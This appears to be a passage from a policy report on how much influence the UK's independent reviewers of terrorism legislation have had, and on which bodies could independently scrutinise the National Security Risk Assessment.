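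Some of the pressure for reform came from others. Muslim student groups had used freedom of information requests to find out how police used the power, and Liberty had backed a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. Anderson had to repeat his recommendation in 2012 before the Home Secretary agreed to a consultation, which she limited to six proposed changes. He thought the changes sensible, but they did not address the main problems. Police could still stop people without suspicion, make them answer questions and start interviews before a solicitor arrived.

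The police also claimed they could copy and keep the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion or a warrant. The public first learned of this from Anderson's reports, and the press then covered it. When he raised it again in 2013, the government added an amendment to a bill already before Parliament.

Interest in the port power was limited until August 2013, when police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, who they thought might be carrying secret American documents taken by Edward Snowden. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. Two parliamentary committees took up the subject, and new amendments followed. In November the High Court ruled in another case that a detained traveller was entitled to have a solicitor present at the interview. The police changed their practice, and the government amended its bill again.

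Anderson did not bring about all 13 changes himself, and some would probably have happened without him. His effect is clearest on phone copying, because he made the practice public. He had also described the problems in detail before most politicians were interested, so they could turn to his reports when they suddenly needed to understand the power. In the main port cases of 2013, all sides relied on the reports and the judges discussed them.

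### *A Question of Trust*

Anderson's most influential report arose from an emergency law passed in 2014. In April that year, the European Union's highest court struck down the directive that had required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. British police relied on these records, so the government put a replacement law through Parliament in a few days. To get the support it needed from its Liberal Democrat partners and the Labour opposition, the government agreed that the new law would expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson would review the whole law on investigatory powers before then.

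Home Office officials advised the Reviewer, David Anderson, to keep his review narrow because Parliament was unlikely to have time for a large bill. He ignored them. In *A Question of Trust* (2015) he called the existing law "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates" and recommended that the government draft a new one from scratch. He wanted the state to be much more open about its powers, judges to authorise warrants, and a single strong body to oversee the system. He did not recommend adding any new powers or removing any already in use.

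According to Anderson, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 implemented the overwhelming majority of his 125 recommendations. Ministers departed from some of them. They accepted that a senior judge should approve warrants but required their own approval as well. They also added a power to make companies keep records of people's internet connections. Anderson had found the evidence for this power inadequate, but the government later made a better case to parliamentary committees.

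The report was well timed, because Parliament had to replace the temporary law before it expired and all the main parties had agreed to the review. A separate panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, then made many of the same recommendations. Its members ranged from former intelligence chiefs to a campaigning journalist, so critics could not easily dismiss it as one-sided. Anderson also credited favourable press coverage, support from judges and MPs, and "political calculation".

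He concluded that a reviewer has the strongest and most direct influence when powerful people disagree and effectively ask the reviewer to decide, as happened with the bulk powers and with his unpublished 2014 report on moving terrorism suspects. Two of his other commissioned reviews could do little more than inform the public and warn of problems. One covered deportations that relied on foreign governments' promises of good treatment, but the deportations had stopped by the time he reported. The other covered a power to remove citizenship that ministers had not yet used.

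### What ministers accepted from Hall

Ministers gave exact totals in their replies to three of Hall's annual reports on terrorism law.

| Report | Recommendations | Accepted | Partly accepted | Refused | What ministers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Acts in 2021 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | Telling police in a code of practice not to seize or view journalistic material |
| Terrorism Acts in 2022 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Abolishing the port power in the Northern Ireland border area |
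| Terrorism Acts in 2023 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Delaying new restrictions on terrorism suspects until they had legal aid |

Ministers moved the remaining recommendation from the 2022 report, on facial recognition for people arriving in small boats, into wider work on the border. Altogether they accepted 20 of the 28 recommendations.

All three refusals concerned proposals to limit what the police or ministers could do. Many of the acceptances gave the authorities more power, such as a change that would let police seize flags supporting banned groups even when they had no prospect of prosecuting anyone. Three refusals are too few to prove much, and ministers did accept some limits. After Hall investigated the port stop of the French publisher Ernest Moret, the Home Office agreed to amend the code of practice to make clear that police should not use the power for public order policing. Still, a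 risk reviewer might expect ministers to behave similarly, readily accepting advice that suits them and resisting advice that restricts them or costs money.

Recommendations that need legislation can take years. In November 2024 ministers were still waiting for a suitable bill to carry out a recommendation from Hall's report on 2018. By December 2025 they had put at least five of his earlier recommendations into the Crime and Policing Bill. One of these, from his report on 2021, was that the government consider a way to divert children from prosecution for terrorism offences. Ministers accepted it in February 2024, and in December 2025 Mahmood told Hall that the bill would create youth diversion orders, aimed at people aged 21 and under. Ministers had promised only to consider the idea, so even a weak acceptance can lead to a proposal in a bill.

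Some government replies cannot be counted as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The Home Office's response to Hall's first annual report on state threats called his three recommendations "well considered" but did not expressly accept or refuse any of them.

### The power against state-linked bodies

Hall's best-known recommendation concerned groups such as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Many politicians wanted to ban the IRGC as a terrorist organisation. In December 2024 Cooper asked Hall whether the government could adapt powers from terrorism law for use against hostile states.

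In his report the following May, Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, argued that Parliament had never meant the Terrorism Act 2000 to apply to states. If it did, American soldiers fighting Islamic State would be committing terrorism, and so would French police breaking up a riot. A ban would also make it an offence to belong to the IRGC, even for conscripts. Hall acknowledged that no court had tested his view and that Clive Walker had set out counterarguments in 2017. For example, the Act's definition of terrorism does not expressly exclude states, and when Parliament debated it, a minister mentioned the Lockerbie bombing, which Libyan intelligence officers carried out.

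Hall recommended a separate power, equivalent to a terrorist ban, for use against foreign intelligence services. The government promised in its National Security Strategy 2025 to take his recommendations forward, a pledge quoted in the campaign group CAGE's *Response to the National Security Strategy 2025 and its expansion of powers*. Ministers introduced a bill on 9 June 2026, more than a year after his report. They said they were fast-tracking it after a wave of antisemitic attacks, according to the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026). The bill became law on 8 July, as UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) records. Five days later the Home Secretary named the IRGC and two other groups as the first bodies she would designate, subject to Parliament's approval, according to the Home Office's *Support for IRGC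 outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026).

The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) trace the power directly to Hall's report, as does The Jewish Chronicle's *MPs back legislation to ban IRGC* (2026). Hall clearly shaped the design, since ministers created a new power instead of extending the old one. He probably had less effect on whether they acted. They had asked him how to copy counter-terrorism powers, which suggests they already wanted something similar. The attacks then gave them a reason to hurry. Ministers also had an interest in crediting Hall, because a new power is easier to defend if an independent reviewer recommended it.

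The government seems to have left out at least one safeguard that Hall wanted. According to *Silencing the Scribes*, by the Substack writer thomaster, it rejected his proposal for a "reasonable excuse" defence for people who obtain information from a designated body. Anderson warned in June 2026 that foreign correspondents could be prosecuted for any contact with sources inside such bodies.

### How far to believe the record

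Most of this evidence comes from Anderson describing his own work or from the Home Office praising someone ministers had appointed. In 2014, Anderson suggested that somebody should research Reviewers' influence over the previous 35 years. He later cited a 2014 study by Jessie Blackbourn that compared the British and Australian reviewers.

Outsiders can check some of Anderson's claims. He counted more than 30 court cases between 2003 and early 2014 that referred to Reviewers' statistics, evidence or opinions, and the judgments are public. But people can cite a report without being persuaded by it. In a Commons debate in January 2014, nine speakers, including the Home Secretary and her Labour shadow, cited one of his reports in support of various arguments. He complained that politicians tended to use his reports selectively in heated debates.

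Anderson also acknowledged that Reviewers deserve little of the credit for one large change. Between 2010 and 2012 the coalition government reduced counter-terrorism powers. It raised the threshold for freezing assets, cut the maximum detention before charge from 28 days to 14, replaced control orders with milder restrictions, and added safeguards for stored DNA and fingerprints. It also repealed the power to stop and search people in the street without suspicion, which police had used more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009.

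Judgments from the European Court of Human Rights had prompted two of these five changes. But Anderson thought the changes came mainly from the two coalition parties' manifestos and their appeal to voters. Lord Carlile did influence one important detail, because the new restrictions on suspects included the two-year limit he had recommended. Anderson's account is more credible because he had reason to exaggerate his office's influence but gave most of the credit to an election.

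### The channels open to a risk reviewer

Anderson said influence came through several channels, including the Reviewer, courts, parliamentary committees, the press, lawyers and campaign groups. He thought few of them were decisive alone. A risk reviewer would have fewer of the other channels.

The courts would help least. A traveller detained by police can sue, and each case gives judges a reason to read the Reviewer's work. The NSRA does not directly affect anyone in this way, so a person who thought its pandemic score too low would struggle to find a legal claim. Bereaved families can demand a public inquiry after a disaster, as they did after Covid-19, and an inquiry can obtain the documents, but by then it is too late to prepare for that disaster.

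Parliament would be more useful, because committees could question the reviewer and then question ministers about the answers. But MPs and peers had most power over terrorism law when ministers needed their votes, as in 2014, and the NSRA rarely has a bill attached. An annual debate might not make up for this, since Lord Jellicoe found the yearly debates on terrorism powers perfunctory. One advantage of having no bill is that the Cabinet Office can correct a score or change its method without waiting years for Parliament to find time.

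Campaigners would probably be less active too. Muslim groups pressed for changes to port stops because police were stopping their members. Nobody knows who will die in the next pandemic, so there is no equivalent group with a current grievance. Families bereaved by the last one and scientists who study extreme risks may care a great deal. Local emergency planners have a practical interest, because they have to use the government's figures. They could tell the reviewer which assumptions seem wrong, although many depend on public bodies for their jobs and may not want to campaign.

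Journalists would mostly ignore the subject until something went wrong. An outbreak abroad or a serious power cut might then draw attention to a risk reviewer's work, as the Miranda case did to Anderson's. The reviewer would need to have published on the subject already, because a secret assessment is hard to investigate in the week when everybody is asking about it. Such an event might come years after the report, or not at all.

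The most promising channel is direct advice to officials. The Treasury's response on asset-freezing suggests that a department will readily fix technical faults when the fix costs little. Many faults in a risk assessment are like this, such as an arithmetical error or too narrow a range. A recommendation to buy more protective equipment or build a vaccine factory is different because a minister has to find the money.

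Disputes about money might give the reviewer the role in which Anderson had most influence. In periodic spending reviews, the Treasury has to choose between departments' competing budget claims. If the health department asked for £500 million to prepare for a pandemic and the Treasury suspected it of exaggerating the risk, both might accept the opinion of an independent reviewer who had seen all the evidence. The reviewer could say whether the evidence supported the risk score and leave ministers to decide what to spend, much as Anderson left proportionality to Parliament in 2016. A reviewer who knew the date of the next spending review could also publish a report a few months before it.

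Even then, ministers could accept every recommendation without preparing any better. The reviewer should therefore check later what the government has done, such as how many masks it has bought or whether a promised plan exists. These findings would be better evidence of the reviewer's influence than the number of recommendations accepted, and the reviewer could sometimes publish them without revealing secrets.

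## Other bodies that could scrutinise the risk assessment

A new office would cost money and take parliamentary time, so ministers would reasonably ask whether another body could do the job. Several bodies already check parts of the NSRA or could start to, and a Lords committee and the Covid-19 Inquiry have each proposed a larger body. Any body that did the job instead of a risk reviewer would need access to the secret evidence, enough expertise to judge it, and independence from the departments that wrote the assessment. It would also need freedom to publish and a way to get the government to reply.

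### Expert groups and red teams

The chief scientific adviser of the department that owns an NSRA entry is often the first scientist to check it. These advisers know the subject and the people who wrote the entry. But they work for the department, and if they lose an argument about a score, nobody outside government hears about it.

In 2021 the Cabinet Office had nine expert groups to challenge its risk assessment. The UK Government promised in January 2025, in its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry, to make this kind of challenge permanent through eight standing groups. The experts would set their own agendas and have "two-way feedback" with the officials in charge.

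Both changes are useful, because a group that sets its own agenda can ask about a risk that officials would prefer to leave alone, and a permanent group can notice if officials ignored its previous advice. The experts may also soon have a better method to work with, as officials are reviewing how they write the NSRA, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk. The Cabinet Office expects to make changes from 2027.

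Of the existing bodies, these groups probably have the best combination of expertise and access. They are less independent, because the Cabinet Office set them up and could presumably close them. They also seem to publish nothing, so an MP cannot find out whether the experts disagreed with the score for a pandemic.

Advisory bodies that exist only because ministers want them can also lapse. In March 2022 the UK Government said it had set up a UK Resilience Forum the year before to hear from outside experts, businesses and charities. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was planning the "inaugural meeting" of a forum with the same name. The new forum may be a grander version of the old one, but this history does not suggest that its future is very secure.

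The Covid-19 Inquiry had also asked for red teams, groups that attack a plan or an argument to find its weaknesses, with members from outside government and the Civil Service. The government agreed that red teams were effective. In 2026 it set one up, with support from the Government Office for Science, to test its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal study of how ready the country is for the emergencies in the NSRA. The red team held sessions on all 23 capabilities in the study. The Cabinet Office referred to the red team's "systemic findings" without describing them.

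However, this red team took the official scenarios as given and asked whether the country could cope with them. Someone also needs to challenge the scenarios themselves. A similar team in 2019 might have found serious gaps in the plans for influenza without asking why officials expected a new coronavirus to cause only 200 deaths.

The Cabinet Office is planning further panels that will draw on technical experts from outside government. They will examine how well prepared the government is for the worst whole-system emergencies, which affect most of national life at once. Officials ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. The panels are due to make recommendations, but when the Cabinet Office described the programme, it did not promise to publish them.

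The government could improve this cheaply by asking the chair of each expert group to publish a short annual letter listing the entries the group had examined, the number of scores it still disagreed with and any advice officials had not answered. Parliament would learn a good deal from eight such letters. But nobody would be responsible for the assessment as a whole, and the Cabinet Office would presumably still choose the chairs.

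### Parliamentary committees

The Intelligence and Security Committee has better access to secret intelligence than any other group of parliamentarians. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, its nine MPs and peers oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with some of the government's other intelligence and security work. The Prime Minister nominates the members and Parliament appoints them. The agencies must normally give the committee the information it asks for, although a minister can veto this. After consulting the committee, the Prime Minister can also remove sensitive passages from its reports, but must lay the rest before Parliament.

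This committee would be well placed to examine the intelligence behind the likelihood score for a terrorist attack. It has no obvious role in checking the scores for floods or natural pandemics, and it would need scientific help with an engineered pathogen.

Besides the committee's complaints about the agencies' cooperation, its chair, Lord Beamish, warned in 2025 that it had too few staff to do its work properly. The committee also wanted its office moved out of the Cabinet Office because it oversees parts of that department. The Cabinet Office compiles the NSRA, so having the committee review the assessment would make this arrangement more awkward.

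The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy looks more suitable on paper. It has 22 members from both Houses, covers the whole of national security, and can require documents, question witnesses and appoint specialist advisers. Its members include Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee that read the Official-Sensitive NSRA in 2021, and Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, who would know how officials put such documents together.

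It is not clear whether the joint committee sees the NSRA, and it has had trouble with simpler requests. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that it had been unable to question the current National Security Adviser in public, although its predecessors in every earlier parliament had been able to question theirs. It called this "an indisputable barrier to effective scrutiny". The science department declined to send a minister to the last hearing of the same inquiry. (The Secretary of State later agreed to appear, but they could not find a date in time.)

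The committee also criticised the government for keeping its 2025 review of policy on China entirely secret. Lord Patten, the last governor of Hong Kong, had told the committee that it would be "crazy" not to show the review to most of the people who could use it. Ministers had already told the Commons that they could not disclose most of the detail without damaging the national interest. They would probably say much the same about the NSRA.

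The committee's formal powers might not help much in such a dispute, because a committee generally needs a vote in the House to enforce a demand for papers against a minister, and the governing party usually has a majority in the Commons. Getting a reply to a report is less of a problem. By convention the government answers select committee reports, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy has since published the government's reply to this one.

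Temporary committees have a different weakness. The House of Lords appointed its 2021 committee for a single inquiry. The committee ceased to exist after reporting, so it could not check whether the next edition of the NSRA was any better.

### The National Audit Office

The National Audit Office is a more serious alternative to a risk reviewer. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. The National Audit Act 1983 gives the auditors a legal right to the documents they reasonably need. In these respects, they are in a much stronger position than the Reviewer.

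The auditors publish their reports, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee then questions senior officials about many of them. The committee can also keep pressing the government after it reports. When it published its report on the early lessons of the pandemic, the UK Government promised it quarterly updates on improvements to risk management until every commitment was complete, which no Reviewer seems to have been promised.

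The National Audit Office already does related work. It has studied severe space weather, and its *Risk management in government*, published in November 2026, covers how well central government bodies manage their risks. Two of the office's directors were among the witnesses at the first public hearing of the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which has just finished an inquiry into how ready the country is for emergencies. Some of the office's staff must also be used to secret material, because it audits the intelligence agencies' accounts.

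The 1983 Act does not let the auditors question the merits of a policy, but this may not matter much, since an estimate of the chance of a chemical attack is not a policy. A bigger obstacle may be that auditors usually ask whether a department has planned properly and spent its money well, and they might be reluctant to tell the Home Office that its estimate was ten times too high. They could hire specialists to assess the estimate, as they do for other subjects.

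They also have the whole of government to cover. If they studied one NSRA entry a year as closely as they studied space weather, they would need more than a century to finish the 2019 list. They would do better to examine a sample of entries together every two or three years. But they write mainly for publication, and a report that left out the secret parts would cover only the material that outside scientists can most easily check themselves.

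### The Lords committee's proposal in 2021

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning wanted the government's emergency plans to face "sustained, independent pressure and annual audit". It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside government departments and led by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would analyse how prepared the country was, set standards and carry out audits, and it could commission research. A standing council of experts would challenge the office's work and help set its direction.

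The committee also wanted the government to set a target for spending on resilience, based on the capabilities that the new office thought the country needed. The office would have set the standards, advised on what to buy and then audited the results, so its auditors would sometimes have been judging their colleagues' advice.

In March 2022 the UK Government agreed with the principle of stronger accountability but worried about weakening "the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". It promised to consider the idea further after the Covid-19 Inquiry and an internal review of how the government handles crises. When the Lords debated the report in January 2023, the minister said the government had "not chosen to establish a new body" but was acting on the spirit of the recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Preparing for Extreme Risks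 (RARPC Report)* (2023).

The government adopted several smaller ideas that served some of the same purposes. The committee had wanted a library of lessons from past emergencies, and the Cabinet Office commissioned a series of reports on such lessons, including the Emergency Planning College's *The UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023). The government also set up a ministerial sub-committee on resilience, and in December 2023 the Deputy Prime Minister gave Parliament the first of what were meant to be annual statements on risk and resilience. But ministers and officials controlled all of these, whereas the committee had wanted somebody independent.

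### The Covid-19 Inquiry's proposal in 2024

In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, recommended setting up a single independent body by statute. She called it the most important of the ten recommendations in her first report. The body would advise the governments of all four UK nations on their planning, assess how well prepared they were and recommend what they needed. It would also consult charities and local public health directors about protecting vulnerable people. She wanted a temporary version within twelve months, so that work could begin before Parliament had passed a law.

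The new Labour government replied in January 2025. It accepted that "independent strategic advice and assessment is an essential component" of a good system, but did not agree to create the body. It said that ministers would always be responsible for policy and spending, and that it wanted more time to find "the appropriate solution". It also mentioned the eight expert groups and a planned law that would give public servants a duty of candour. Such a duty might make officials more honest with a reviewer, but it would not by itself entitle any outsider to read the NSRA.

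Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, thought the government had avoided the recommendation, and that seems fair. Ministers had said in 2022 that they would wait for the inquiry. The inquiry then recommended a body with a firmer legal basis than the one the Lords committee had proposed, and different ministers asked for more time. Hallett's twelve-month deadline passed in July 2025, and no such body seems to exist as of early December 2026.

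Neither the Lords committee's recommendation nor the inquiry's mentioned classified material. If Parliament created either proposed body without a right to see such material, it would face the same limits as the Climate Change Committee.

### The argument in 2026

The government is still defending the present structure. In July 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) questioned Dame Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, and Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office. Eagle responded to a fire chief's suggestion of a lead agency for resilience by saying, "I would not get too hung up on structures". She thought a separate emergency organisation would have to prepare for everything "without having any of the specialist knowledge" that departments had. Hargreaves warned that people would come to see resilience as somebody else's task. He thought existing organisations in local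 emergency planning would similarly pass their responsibilities on to any new body.

These are good arguments against an agency that would take over emergency preparation, but much weaker ones against an agency that would only check it. The health department, for example, still manages hospitals even though the National Audit Office might examine how it does so. But Eagle's point about specialist knowledge does apply to a risk reviewer, who would need advisers for almost every entry in the assessment.

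Hargreaves also explained why governments learn less than they might from foreign colleagues, who do not admit to doing a bad job: "You present your best possible story". A department that assesses its own risks and preparations has much the same temptation, which helps the case for outside scrutiny.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November 2026. It found the country underprepared and the government apparently complacent. It recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, although Eagle had argued against this, and a Chief Resilience Officer at the top level of the Civil Service. It also wanted the Prime Minister to make an annual statement to Parliament, and the government to publish how well the UK meets NATO's seven basic commitments on civil preparedness.

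Neither the report's summary nor the list of key recommendations in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) proposes an independent body to check the NSRA. The new Chief Resilience Officer would apparently be a senior civil servant, whereas the Lords committee of 2021 wanted its Chief Risk Officer to lead an office outside the departments. A senior official with a clear job might do more to get masks bought and plans written, but could hardly check colleagues' estimates independently.

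In a Lords debate in July 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer wanted a future law on defence readiness to create an independent body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee". It would check the government's progress on preparedness, with annual reports to Parliament. The government has promised a defence readiness bill, which officials were working on that summer. It is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning, and expects to publish the results in 2027. Parliament could use either the bill or the review to create a risk reviewer or a larger body, if ministers agreed.

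### An open committee with a few cleared members

Parliament could also combine the two models. A statutory committee of perhaps ten scientists, engineers and emergency planners would do most of its work in public, as the Climate Change Committee does. Three members would have developed vetting and would read the secret evidence for the others.

A committee with some security-cleared members would suit the NSRA well, because most of the document can be read without clearance. The cleared members could concentrate on the rest.

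The open and cleared members would have difficulty agreeing on a report. Suppose the open members thought the country could handle a natural pandemic, but the cleared members had read intelligence about a pathogen that would defeat the available vaccines. The cleared members could not tell their colleagues why they were more worried. The open members would have to sign a conclusion they could not check, or refuse and leave readers wondering why. It would be more honest for the cleared members to write and sign their own chapter. They would then be doing the work of a risk reviewer, but as a group of three who could disagree with one another.

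A committee would also be slower to set up than a single office. Ministers would have to find ten suitable people, and Parliament would have to decide what each of them could see. The government has already declined to create two bodies of roughly this size.

### Comparing the options

The last two rows of the table assume that Parliament creates the body by statute, gives it a right of access and requires ministers to reply.

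| Body | Access to secret evidence | Expertise | Independence | Publication | Getting a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert groups and red teams | Good, but officials can withdraw it | Strong in each field | Limited, because the Cabinet Office runs them | None apparent | Private feedback |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Legal right to the agencies' material, with a ministerial veto | Strong on intelligence, weak on science | Fairly strong, but short of staff | Yes, after cuts by the Prime Minister | By custom |
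| Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy | Unclear for the NSRA | Former ministers and officials, with advisers | Strong | Yes | By custom |
| National Audit Office | Legal right to documents | Strong on planning, weaker on forecasts | Very strong | Yes, with little secret material | By custom, with hearings |
| Open committee with cleared members | Legal right for a few members | Widest | Strong, if ministers cannot dismiss members | Yes, with a separate secret part | Legal duty |
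| Risk reviewer with cleared advisers | Legal right | Depends on the advisers | Strong on the same condition, but rests mainly on one person | Yes, with limited cuts | Legal duty |

Comparing the existing bodies with a risk reviewer is slightly unfair, because they are real and have ordinary faults, while the reviewer is a well-designed office that does not exist. Parliament could improve the existing bodies too, for example by asking the National Audit Office to report on the NSRA every three years and funding it to get specialist advice. If ministers refused to create anything new, that would probably be the best option.

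A mixed committee could give Parliament a public verdict on the secret evidence at least as well as an individual could, and the auditors could do much of this work.

An individual reviewer would be better than an audit body or a committee at answering an urgent question about secret evidence. Anderson took six days to advise three ministers on moving terrorism suspects, because he already knew the files and had nobody to negotiate with. An audit usually takes months, and a committee has to agree on its wording. If a minister defended a spending cut by citing a secret estimate, a risk reviewer who had already studied the estimate could tell Parliament within days whether it supported the minister's argument.

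This advantage applies only to a minority of the NSRA's entries, though the secret part of the subject may be growing. As part of a new home defence programme, the government is rebuilding its "war books", the operational plans for a conflict, and intends to hold an exercise in 2027 to practise responding to an attack on the UK. Open bodies will be able to examine little of the plans or the exercise.

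The UK could have both a risk reviewer and a larger body. If Parliament eventually created the body Hallett wanted, the reviewer could join it and lead its security-cleared members. Until then, the reviewer could concentrate on the secret entries in the risk assessment.
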